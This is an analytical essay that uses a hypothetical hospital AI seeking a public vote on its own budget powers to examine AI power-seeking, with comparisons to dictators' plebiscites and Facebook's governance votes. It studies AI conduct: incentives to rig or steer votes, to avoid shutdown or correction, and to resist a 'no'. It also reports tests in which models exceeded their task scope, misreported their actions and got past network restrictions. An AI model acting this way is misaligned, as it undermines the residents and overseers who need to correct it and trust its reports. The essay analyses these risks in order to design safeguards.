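Participants were also volunteers, mostly paid, and the median conversation in the 2026 experiments on political opinions lasted 14 minutes. Few people would choose to spend that long discussing a health budget with a chatbot. The hospital AI might have less trouble than a political campaign in getting people to talk, since residents already have to talk to it about their appointments.

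The most important gap in this evidence is that no model argued for its own powers. Residents might trust an AI less when it asks for something for itself. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's mistakes about economics when they thought it was politically biased. But participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and it still shifted their views. Residents might also trust the hospital AI more than an unfamiliar chatbot because it has handled their care competently for years. I can only guess, but I expect suspicion to reduce the effect without removing it.

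### The comparison with state media

Most opposition newspapers had disappeared before the French vote of 1851, which was objectionable because voters couldn't hear the case against Louis-Napoléon or check what his government told them. Critics of the hospital AI can publish what they like. But if only the AI holds the records of waiting times, spending and results, they have little evidence to use, and the same objection applies. It mostly disappears if independent auditors can see those records.

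When a ruler controls the media, people learn not to believe official reports, a problem the AI might avoid. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to a leader who can sometimes replace an official report with a message of her choice, without the audience knowing whether she has.

Suppose residents think there is a one-in-five chance that the hospital AI has replaced the trial's result with a success. In the 70 cities where the powers wouldn't help, this produces 14 false successes. The AI can run a stricter trial that useless powers pass only two times in seven, which adds 16 false successes in the other 56 cities. The total is again 30, and residents still approve in 60 cities. But if they think the chance of replacement is more than three in seven, false successes outnumber true ones even when the trial itself is perfect, so careful residents ignore every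 success and approve nowhere.

So if everyone knows that a ruler controls every report, the reports can't persuade careful voters, although real voters may be less careful. An AI with a long record of accurate reporting can persuade even careful voters, because they have good reason to believe its results. The comparison with state media therefore leaves out one way an honest AI could be harder to resist than a dishonest government.

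### Rival AI systems and direct questions

One reply is that residents could use another AI system to argue against the hospital AI. A residents' group could probably afford one, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in the *Science* experiments that a small, freely available model became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one when a second model picked its most persuasive replies. However, none of the experiments described here had two AI systems argue opposite sides to the same person, so we don't know whether their effects would cancel out.

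If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, the side that makes more claims may have the advantage in a contest between two AI systems. A rival system would help more if a third party checked both sides' claims. Altman proposes publicly funded tools that would let civic groups verify claims quickly and give plain summaries of a measure's advantages, disadvantages and costs.

The rival also has to be independent. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that companies could tilt such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If one company supplied both the hospital AI and its opponent, residents would be less protected than they seemed. A rival that stood to gain control of the budget would have its own reasons to exaggerate.

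Suppose a rival also audits every successful trial and exposes half of the false successes. In the original example, this leaves 15 of the 30 false successes, so residents approve in 45 cities and are right in 30 of them. But if the hospital AI knows in advance how good the audit will be, it can run a laxer trial that useless powers pass six times in seven. The trial then succeeds in 60 of the 70 cities where the powers wouldn't help. The audit exposes 30 of these false successes, so residents again approve in 60 cities, half of them wrongly.

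An audit has to expose more than four in seven false successes to push approvals below 60 if the AI knows how good the audit will be when it sets the trial's rules. A weaker audit could still help if the AI had to set the rules before learning this. If the AI then made the trial too lax, residents would reject every success.

Another reply is that voters could question the hospital AI directly. It could answer everyone at length, whereas a minister can't answer every resident and may avoid difficult questions. But AI systems have proved most persuasive in private conversation, so inviting residents to question it one by one could amount to letting it campaign. It would be safer for residents to submit written questions and for the AI to publish one short answer to each, early enough for auditors to check the answers against its records before the vote.

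Asking the AI questions works well when residents want to know something it would prefer not to mention, such as which services lost money during the trial. It helps much less when the trial's rules are already public. In the original example, residents know that useless powers would pass the trial three times in seven. If they asked the AI about this, it would answer truthfully, and they would still approve the powers in 60 cities. To do better they would need a stricter trial, which the council would have to be able to design and run without the AI's agreement.

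## Whether an AI has a stake in the answer

A ruler who calls a vote on his own powers usually stands to gain office, money or safety from prosecution. Voters in 1851 could see what Louis-Napoléon would gain from a yes and take that into account. The hospital AI has no salary and no fear of prison, and it is much harder to tell whether the AI has any similar reason to want a yes.

An asker has a stake in the answer if a yes serves its goals even when it doesn't benefit the people who give that answer. An AI system that reliably chooses whatever makes a yes more likely has a stake, whether or not it has feelings.

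### How a harmless goal could produce a stake

The usual argument that an AI would have a stake applies even to an AI whose goals have nothing to do with power. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because any sufficiently advanced system will have certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources, unless its designers counteract them.

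Suppose the hospital AI's goal is to shorten waiting times. Money, information and continued operation would help with this and with almost any other goal. A system that is good at finding ways to reach its goals will work this out and try to get these things, unless another of its aims matters more. The AI would then have a reason to want a yes vote, which would help it get a larger share of the budget, even if nobody gave it a desire for power. A reason of this kind to want power, resources or continued operation is called an instrumental incentive.

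In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. He paired it with an "orthogonality" thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. On this view, we can't assume that a very intelligent hospital AI would come to care about residents for their own sake and so would never mislead them.

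### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this argument for simplified agents. The agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows which one it is in, and receives a reward in each. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

For example, an agent might have to choose between a door that leads to shutdown and a door that leads to two other states, either of which it can stay in for good. There are six ways to assign rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to shutdown and the two other states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. An agent that cares about its long-run reward therefore does best to avoid shutdown in the other four. With nine states behind the second door, it would do best to avoid shutdown in nine cases out of ten.

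More generally, the theorem shows that if the lasting outcomes behind one option include a copy of those behind another, at least as many ways of assigning the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost is stuck on the final screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes, so most ways of assigning the rewards favour survival, even though few resemble the game's own score. They infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

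The same reasoning applies to the hospital AI's share of the budget. With 40% it could choose from many more spending plans than with 10%, so most ways of scoring those plans would favour a yes answer.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It covers optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments with the right symmetries, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. "Most" also means most of the ways of shuffling the rewards, with each way counted equally. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, and a developer who successfully made the AI aim at what residents want would have picked one of the exceptions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* acknowledges this but adds that such rewards may be hard to specify. Turner has since argued that trained systems don't generally aim at the reward used to train them, and *The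 Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a reason to be cautious about applying such theorems to them. The theorem is therefore good evidence about what to expect from an AI whose goals nobody knows, but weak evidence about any particular system.

### What the critics dispute and what they accept

Some philosophers doubt that power is a convergent goal at all. Dmitri Gallow argues that agents with different goals will often want different means, so one might expect "instrumental divergence" instead. He also points out that if power is defined so that it is useful by definition, for example as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, the claim that agents want power is true but uninteresting. Gallow does accept that some goals are convergent: he finds that rational agents would tend to preserve their present desires and to prefer choices that leave them more choices later.

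That concession matters for the hospital AI. A larger share of the budget seems to leave it more choices later, since it could still spend the extra money exactly as the officials would have.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original argument against Gallow's objections. He considers an agent whose final goals are unknown, and defines one position as giving the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of results. He proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the extra options improve its prospects in every direction, as more money might, the agent is practically certain to choose them, and will accept some risk to get them.

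But in real choices, gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney shows that nobody can rank all positions by power in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will choose. For example, suppose the hospital AI could have either the right to block any one spending plan or the ability to make any one plan more likely. It would want to block the few bad plans if it found most plans acceptable, but to promote the few good ones if it found most plans nearly worthless. Calling either option "more power" doesn't help predict which one the AI would choose.

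Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to reach from there. It predicts much less for an agent in a world where many others hold power and seeking it has serious downsides. The hospital AI is in the second position, at least while auditors, courts and the council can act against it. Tarsney doesn't claim that actual AI systems will have anything like random goals.

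*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes a different step in the argument. Power may make an agent more likely to achieve some goal, but the agent won't necessarily pursue power, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. An AI that wanted to shorten waiting times and to be honest with residents might see that a misleading question would help shorten them, and still not write one. Showing that AI will cause a catastrophe would require showing that it cares so little about the consequences that it would accept disempowering humanity to gain power.

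This objection is strong against predictions of catastrophe but weaker here. A hospital AI would need much less indifference than a catastrophe would require to ask for 70% when residents want 40%, or to mention a trial's successes before its failures. People who would never stage a coup often do similar things. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) says such criticisms "change the empirical burden" without removing the concern, which seems right. Whether an AI has a stake has to be investigated for each AI.

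### When an AI gains from a true answer

An AI with no stake of its own could have a good reason to ask honestly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a robot that wants whatever a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, tell the person its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

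In the hospital example, suppose wider powers for the AI would be worth +10 to residents with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Residents know which, but the AI doesn't. An AI that cares only about residents expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 if it takes the powers without asking. If it asks and obeys, residents say yes only when the powers would help. A no leaves things as they are, which is worth 0, so the AI expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking gains 4 because residents refuse the powers when they would do harm. Steering residents to a yes would lose this gain, so the AI has an incentive to get a true answer.

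Suppose instead that the AI gets 10 for any yes and nothing for a no, whatever happens to residents. It expects 6 if it asks honestly, because residents say yes 60% of the time, and up to 10 if it can steer the answer.

| What the AI does | Residents expect | An AI that cares only about residents expects | An AI that gets 10 for any yes expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the powers without asking | 2 | 2 | 0 |
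| Asks honestly and obeys | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Makes sure of a yes | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Both AIs expect 6 from an honest vote, so nobody could tell them apart by how they fare in honest votes. They differ in what they gain by steering the vote. When the AI guarantees a yes, residents do no better than if it had never asked them, and the council learns nothing from the result.

Many systems would probably fall between these two. If residents never make mistakes, an AI that cares about them but also gets a bonus for a yes gains by steering only when the bonus is more than 10, which is the harm a wrong yes does. If residents answer correctly only 80% of the time, a bonus of about 4.5 is enough, because an honest vote then benefits them less.

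An AI that gains nothing for itself from new powers might still avoid an honest vote. Suppose the powers are worth 10 if they help, −10 if they harm and 0 if the AI doesn't take them, and the AI is 60% sure they would help. Taking them without asking has an expected value of 2. Asking residents has an expected value of 4 if they are right 80% of the time, but only 2 if they are right 60% of the time. In this example, asking is better only if residents are more likely to be right than the AI is when it assumes the powers would help. An AI that was 95% sure would expect 9 from taking the powers, but only 8.5 from asking residents who were right 90% of the time. It would also expect 9 from steering residents to a yes.

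Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when people reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Because the hospital AI knows more than residents do, it may regard them much as the car regards the toddler. It would then have the same motive as a sincere reformer who is sure that voters are wrong. An AI that cares about residents has no selfish stake in their answer, but it also has to doubt its own judgement enough to want that answer.

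In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. The hospital AI has residents' complaints, messages and appointment records, and it might conclude from them that it already had its answer.

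### Changing the answer instead of learning it

Rigging means acting to change the answer one will receive instead of learning it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal account of when an AI has a reason to do this. The AI in the paper starts out unsure which reward function, or rule for scoring outcomes, it should follow, and it learns which one from what people tell it while it is already acting.

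In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts whatever the parent says. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. Whether the child can rig the answer depends on what the parents would say.

Suppose both parents would say "banker" or both would say "doctor", with equal probability. The child then learns the same thing from either parent. This way of learning is uninfluenceable, meaning the right answer depends only on facts about the world, not on anything the child does.

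Suppose instead that the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can now choose a career by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother. This way of learning is riggable, because the child's action changes which reward function it should expect to end up with. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career she recommends. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by doing so and only 1 by asking the father.

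A way of learning is unriggable if nothing the learner does can change the reward function it should expect to learn on average. Every uninfluenceable way of learning is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong, because the learner's choices may affect which answer it gets. Suppose a child learns which of two careers to pursue by asking one parent, and each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The child has an even chance of each answer whichever parent it asks, but when the parents disagree, its choice of parent determines the answer.

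In one set of experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent in a small grid had to walk to a parent to ask, and lost 0.1 in reward for each step. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer, and expected a reward of 5.2. If the mother's answer was the right one, it actually got 2.45. The hospital AI would make the same mistake if it consulted whichever residents were easiest to reach, even if it had no preference for a yes.

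Two other results from the grid resemble the behaviour of rulers. When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it still went to ask her before collecting its money, although going straight there would have earned 9.9 instead of 9.5. It did so because "banker" became its official goal only once she had answered. A ruler who is certain of winning has a similar reason to hold a vote. When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking and went for the money. An AI that expects a no may similarly never ask. The agent's own scoring treated the two careers as equally likely until it had asked, so it valued going for the money at 4.9, when the correct value was −0.1.

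Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to tie the AI's goal to something it can't affect. If an AI is told to follow the instruction that people will put in an envelope in an hour, it can write the instruction itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to follow the instruction they would have put there if nobody had switched it on. For the hospital AI, the equivalent rule would be to accept the answer that residents would have given if it had not tried to persuade them.

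Nobody can observe that answer directly. The city could approximate it by surveying a random sample of residents before the AI knew that a vote was coming, though the AI would already have shaped their experience of the service. A deeper difficulty, which Armstrong and colleagues note, is that if people can change the way an AI learns while it is running, that way of learning will almost certainly be riggable. The remedy therefore requires people to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as asking, but residents would reasonably want to change the rules when they found them to be bad.

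### What tests have found

Developers have reported that some of their systems go beyond what people authorised them to do. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

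OpenAI had already stopped some of its work that month, after an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and the company ended the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

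These reports are good evidence that current systems sometimes ignore limits, but much weaker evidence of why they do. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, and Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within bounds. The overreach may therefore come from training that taught the model to finish its work. An agent that takes access it needs for a task may not tend to acquire access in general.

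A more informative test would offer an agent access that was no use for its current task. If the agent took it anyway, that would be some evidence of a general tendency to gain power. Tests of what a model writes are less direct. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* uses InstrumentalEval, which gives models six kinds of task based on the classic list of drives. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring 0.5 or higher count as instrumental. This measures how often a model produces instrumental reasoning, but a model could score highly without acting on that reasoning.

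Persistence alone might cause trouble in a vote. If the council told the hospital AI to get the new budget approved, a persistent AI might treat residents' doubts as an obstacle to push through. Inaccurate reports from the AI are probably a bigger concern, because the council would depend on its account of what it had told residents and how they had replied.

### The company's stake

The company that supplies the AI has a more familiar stake. Suppose the city's health budget is $500 million and the company charges 1% of whatever the AI manages. It earns $500,000 a year when the AI decides 10% of the budget, $2 million at 40%, the share the median resident wants, and $3.5 million at 70%. A flat fee would remove this reason to ask for more than residents want, but a yes vote in one city would still help the company sell the system to others.

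The company's stake could also become the AI's. If developers trained the system on whether cities renewed their contracts, they might unintentionally teach it to win approval. Even an AI with no stake of its own would operate under a company's instructions. The company could choose which facts the AI mentioned to residents, so an honest AI could still give them a selective account.

Companies don't always follow their short-term interest. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and Jain described a "trade-off" between safety and other aims. But giving up the launch might also have protected the company's reputation, so it is hard to say how much the company sacrificed. The decision is weak evidence of what a supplier would do if a local vote went against it and few people were watching.

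### Could an AI have no stake, and could outsiders tell?

An AI with no stake in the answer seems possible in principle, and in this respect AI could do better than any ruler. Developers have some influence over what an AI aims at, but nobody could have removed Louis-Napoléon's interest in staying in power. Critics of instrumental convergence are right that intelligence alone doesn't make an AI want a larger budget.

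One approach is to make the AI indifferent to the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss earlier work on corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it, restrict it or shut it down. That work tried to adjust an AI's goals so that it would accept being switched off, and achieved indifference at best. An AI indifferent to the result of a vote would have no reason to rig it, but also no reason to ask a clear question.

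In the other approach, that of the off-switch game, the AI cares about residents and is unsure what they want, which gives it a reason to ask well. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more options. A system deciding on thousands of hospital contracts has many options, so its supplier would be under pressure to make it more confident. Its confidence might also grow with its record of success, which would weaken its reason to ask just as the city was considering giving it more power.

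If a supplier claimed to have built an AI with no stake in the answer, the council could check part of that claim from outside. It could read the contract and ask to see the instructions the company gives the AI and what the company rewarded in training. It could also have the AI draft two consultations based on identical facts, one about widening the AI's own powers and one about widening a rival system's. If the AI consistently presented its own case more favourably, that would be good evidence of a stake.

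Equal treatment would be weaker evidence that the AI had no stake. It might behave differently in a real vote, or steer in a way that the test didn't measure, such as letting a service decline. The failures of GPT-6.1 Astra are known because its developer looked for them and disclosed them. A city would usually have far less access to an AI than its developer has, and would have to trust that developer, the company with the largest stake in the result.

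How much this matters depends on how sure the council can be that the AI is not steering the vote. In the earlier example, wider powers would help residents with probability 0.6, and an honest vote always gives the right answer. If the council thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI steers every vote to a yes, then after a yes it should be about 94% confident that the powers would help. If the chance of steering is 50%, it should be only 75% confident. If it is sure that the AI steers, it should stay at 60%, its confidence before the vote.

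French voters in 1851 knew whether the man consulting them had a stake in the answer. Residents consulted by the hospital AI would not, so they might put too little trust in an honest AI or too much in one that was steering the result. Some future AI may well have no stake, but a city that couldn't verify this would be safer treating the system like a contractor bidding for more work, and listening to its reasons without letting it run the vote.

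## What the asker loses when the public says no

Even if a city can't tell whether the hospital AI has a stake in the answer, it could protect itself by making sure the AI loses something if residents say no. This is a question of accountability, and the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of that term fits votes well.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and answer the forum's questions, and it may face consequences after the forum judges it. For Bovens, consequences don't have to follow in every case, but they must be possible. Otherwise the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as having to explain its conduct in front of television cameras,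 and someone other than the forum can impose them. Auditors who expose waste usually can't punish anyone, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

Bovens separates accountability from transparency, because publishing records doesn't oblige anyone to answer for them. He also separates it from consultation, which gathers views before a decision, while accountability concerns what the actor has already done. By this definition, a vote on giving the hospital AI a larger share would not hold it to account unless residents could also judge how it had spent its first 10%, and it could lose something as a result.

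### Two rulers who lost and left

According to Johnson's *Exit de Gaulle*, de Gaulle asked French voters in April 1969 to approve elected regional assemblies and to turn the Senate from a legislative body into an advisory one. He had promised to resign if he lost. Voters rejected the proposals, and he resigned within hours. The president of the Senate, the body he had tried to weaken, took over as president of France until the next election.

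General Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since the coup of 1973, did not leave so willingly. His constitution of 1980 made him president for eight years and then required a yes-or-no vote on eight more. On 5 October 1988, 54.7% voted no and 43% yes. *Oscars* (Kornbluh, 2013), which draws on declassified American documents, reports that the government stopped publishing hourly counts and claimed that yes was ahead. The government hoped to provoke street clashes that would justify calling in the army, but the police refused an order to let demonstrators through.

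At one in the morning Pinochet asked the other commanders in the junta for extraordinary powers and spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. The air force commander, Fernando Matthei, refused, telling him that he had already had his chance as the official candidate and lost. The others refused too. This account comes from an informant quoted in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting The Night*, which notes that other versions had reached the press. Chileans elected a civilian government the following year.

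De Gaulle kept a promise that would have been hard to enforce, and Pinochet gave way because the people he needed would not help him. If the public said no to an AI, the result would have to bind it in one of these ways, either through the AI keeping its own promise or through the people it needs refusing to help it.

### Dictators who could hardly lose

Pinochet's defeat is a poor guide to plebiscites because dictators almost never lose the ones they call, as the political scientists Penadés and Velasco point out in *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* (2023). In a 2022 article in the *European Political Science Review*, they found that dictators held plebiscites more often in the early years of a regime and where one man's rule looked less secure, as in military regimes. They concluded that dictators use these votes to coerce people rather than to include them.

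In the 2023 article they tested whether plebiscites help authoritarian regimes survive. They compared the lifespans of regimes that held at least one plebiscite with those of regimes that held none, using 268 regimes from 1946 to 2008. They controlled for income, natural resources, regime type and the number of other elections. In one statistical model, a regime that had held a plebiscite was over 27% less likely to fall at any given time. In another, it lasted over 46% longer. The estimates barely changed when they left out the 54 regimes that had not yet ended.

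These figures may well overstate the effect, because a regime that falls in its second year has had little time to hold a vote. Suppose plebiscites had no effect on survival, and every regime had a 5% chance each year of holding its first one. About 10% of the regimes that lasted two years would have held one, compared with 64% of those that lasted twenty, so regimes that held plebiscites would still tend to have lasted longer. The finding that most plebiscites come early reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

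Penadés and Velasco also examined coups and mass protests year by year, an analysis less open to this objection. Coups became less likely in the first few years after a plebiscite and stayed rare for about ten more before the effect disappeared. The evidence on protest is weaker because a clear fall appeared only when they allowed for the time since both presidential and other elections, which cut their sample from 1,261 observations to 495.

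Their explanation is that a huge yes makes it harder for opponents to act together. Someone who would join a protest if thousands of others did has to believe that they would. After a 95% yes, she can't tell which of her neighbours agree with her, even if she doubts the count, because almost anyone might be a supporter or be willing to pass for one. Rivals inside the regime also learn that the ruler controls the officials who produced the result. The result can have these effects without changing anyone's mind. When Pinochet held a "national consultation" in 1978, which settled no question of policy, the clandestine opposition urged Chileans, "Do not say YES when you mean NO".

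Bovens traces the idea of accountability to 1085, when William I of England made landowners declare what they owned and swear loyalty to him. Today we expect rulers to account to the public, but a dictator's plebiscite is closer to William's practice because voters declare themselves to the ruler. The vote can produce obedience without legitimacy, since people comply because they expect everyone else to, whether or not the ruler has a right to rule.

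Something similar could happen with the hospital AI, although it can't arrest anyone. Suppose that 45 of every 100 residents want it to have more of the budget and 55 don't. The AI collects the answers through the accounts residents use to book their operations, and 20 of the 55 say yes because they don't want to annoy the system that books them, so the result is 65% in favour. A doctor who thinks the AI neglects mental health care now believes that most of the city is against her, and councillors who had planned to cut its share may drop the idea. This could happen even if the residents' fear were unjustified. A secret ballot run by someone else would remove most of the problem. So would independent polls, which residents of an open city could commission more easily than Chileans could in 1978.

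### What losing could mean for an AI

An AI has no office to resign from. The nearest equivalents are for the city to withdraw the AI's permission to spend money, or for the company to retrain or retire it.

Withdrawing permission is the closest equivalent to resignation. It takes away the AI's power, but the threat of it would influence only an AI that acts to keep that power. For such an AI, we can calculate how much difference the threat would make. Suppose the AI wants as large a share as possible and knows only that the median resident wants between 20% and 60%, with every value equally likely. If it loses nothing when the public says no, its best choice is to ask for 60%, and it wins five times in eight.

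If the AI loses its present 10% of the budget when the public says no, and city staff would spend that money equally well, its best request falls to 55%. Each point it stands to lose lowers the request by half a point. For the request to fall to 40%, the middle of the range, the AI would have to lose something it valued as much as 40 points of the budget. It has only 10 to lose, so the risk of a no gives it little reason to ask for less.

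A penalty for losing restrains the asker only if it doesn't fall on the voters too. If nobody can take over the AI's work, a no vote also deprives residents of a service, and the AI's best request goes back up to 60%, which wins three times in four. De Gaulle's promise to resign similarly put his office at risk and also put pressure on voters who disliked his reforms but wanted him to stay.

Even a well-aimed penalty gives the AI more reason to rig the vote. In the earlier example, the AI got 10 for any yes, and an honest vote gave it 6 while steering gave it 10. If it also loses 10 after a no, an honest vote gives it only 2, so the gain from steering rises from 4 to 8. Penalties are therefore much safer when the AI has no part in running the vote.

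Retraining has no real counterpart in politics, because a defeated ruler keeps his opinions. In principle it could do more good than dismissal, by correcting whatever residents objected to. But the company would do the retraining, probably for every city at once, and residents couldn't easily check what had changed. The company might also treat a lost vote as a failure to avoid next time and train the AI to win votes, when residents had only wanted it to stop asking for money.

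Retirement may not result from the vote, though it sounds like the most severe loss. Companies replace their models whenever they have better ones, so a model due to be retired next year loses little from a no vote this year. Its successor might come from the same company and have much the same aims, as when a party changes its leader and stays in government. Copies of the retired system could also still be running in other cities.

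The company is easier to penalise than the AI. It would lose its fee if the city took back the 10%, whether or not the AI cared. The contract could also deny the company any fee for the year in which a vote failed. This would give the company a reason to stop the AI from asking for too much, but also a reason to want a persuasive AI.

### Who makes the no count

These penalties matter only if somebody can impose them. A no vote binds an AI if people can enforce it, or if the AI is corrigible and lets them carry it out.

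Pinochet needed soldiers to seize the capital, police to clear the way and commanders to sign his document, and enough of them refused. The opposition had also organised its own count with American help, so the government couldn't simply announce a different result. The hospital AI might need far fewer people. If it orders the payments and keeps the accounts, it could go on spending after a no vote without asking anyone. The council could enforce the result if the bank took instructions from it, or if hospital managers could refuse payments it had not approved. Before holding a vote, a city could list the people whose cooperation the AI would need in order to ignore the result. If there are none, the vote is advisory, even if the ballot paper calls it binding.

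A corrigible AI would be more like de Gaulle, who resigned as promised when he lost his referendum. But French voters had watched de Gaulle for almost thirty years by then. A city would have much less evidence about an AI, which could accept small corrections for years and still resist a large one. It also matters whose corrections the AI accepts. If it was trained to stop when its developer told it to, residents would depend on the company to pass on their answer, and the company would lose money by doing so.

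Enforcement and corrigibility protect a city best when they don't depend on each other. Suppose the council is 90% sure that the AI would accept a no, and 90% sure that city staff could take the money back if the AI didn't accept it. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that the no would fail. If staff could take the money back only through systems that the AI runs, they would fail whenever the AI resisted, and the chance would be 10%.

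Elected leaders have a further reason to respect a no. A prime minister who loses a referendum can often stay in office, but she faces voters again within a few years, and they can punish her for ignoring the result. The hospital AI never stands for election. In this respect it is like a dictator, for whom the plebiscite is the only vote that matters, though dictators usually make sure in advance that they will win.

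Judges and central bankers don't stand for election either, and few people regard them as dictators. Unlike dictators, they have powers that others set and can change. The same would be true of the hospital AI while it only advises the council. Residents could vote out councillors who let it ignore a no, which would fit Bovens's point that someone other than the forum may impose the consequences. This protection weakens as the council comes to rely on the AI, because new councillors would also be unable to do without it.

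### What companies did with the answers

Companies that have asked the public about their own rules have faced little risk of having to obey the answer. Facebook is the clearest example. According to the privacy group EPIC, Facebook put a proposed change to its governing documents to a user vote if 7,000 users commented on it. The result was binding only if more than 30% of active users voted.

Facebook held the first vote in April 2009. More than 600,000 people took part, about 0.3% of its 200 million users, and roughly 74% of them backed the company's new governing documents. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) reported that Facebook would adopt them although the result wasn't binding. In June 2012, about 87% of the 342,632 voters wanted to keep the existing documents, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, but Facebook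 changed them anyway.

In November 2012 Facebook proposed ending the voting, among other changes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice president, wrote that the trigger had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, and that the company was now publicly traded and accountable to regulators around the world. Users voted for seven days in December, and 589,141 of the 668,872 who took part (88%) wanted to keep the existing documents. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) put the number of votes needed at 300 million, about 450 times the turnout. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) announced the result, and the new documents took effect the same day.

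Facebook had a point about turnout. Fewer than one user in a thousand had voted, and people who choose to vote on a privacy policy are unlikely to resemble everyone else. But its rule effectively counted everyone who didn't vote as a supporter of the company. The opposite rule, requiring 30% of users to approve any change, would have blocked even the popular documents of 2009. A vote among a few thousand randomly chosen users would have avoided both problems. Facebook remained free to decide for itself in all three votes, and it followed the result only when users had voted its way.

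After 2012 Facebook still published its proposals and invited comments, and it planned a way for users to put questions to its chief privacy officer. In Bovens's terms, it kept the duties to inform and to answer but gave up the vote, the only part of the scheme that could have had consequences. Schrage's remark about regulators is only a partial reply. Regulators can impose heavy penalties, but they do so when a company breaks the law, and a change that users dislike may be lawful. His better evidence is that comments, together with talks with regulators, had led Facebook to clarify its proposals on sharing information with its affiliates. This advisory process changed the text, which the two votes of 2012 did not do.

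Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose "Democracy Levels" for comparing such schemes by how much decision-making power an authority has handed to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation used for self-driving cars. The table applies their definitions to the hospital AI, treating it as the authority.

| Level | What the public's answer does | The hospital AI's share of the budget |
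|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone | The AI sets its own share |
| 1 | Informs the authority, which chooses when to ask and what to make of the answer | The AI asks when it likes and interprets the replies |
| 2 | Takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance | The residents' figure applies unless the AI can show, on published grounds, that it is unworkable |
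| 3 | Binds the authority | The residents' figure applies |
| 4 | Binds the authority, and certain events start a vote automatically | A binding vote takes place whenever waiting times pass a set limit |
| 5 | Also settles when and how such votes take place | Residents can rewrite the rules for these votes |

Formally, Facebook's scheme was at level 4, since users' comments started the vote and a large enough turnout made it binding. In practice it never rose above level 1. Even formally it was never at level 5, because the company kept control of the voting rules and could abolish the votes through them.

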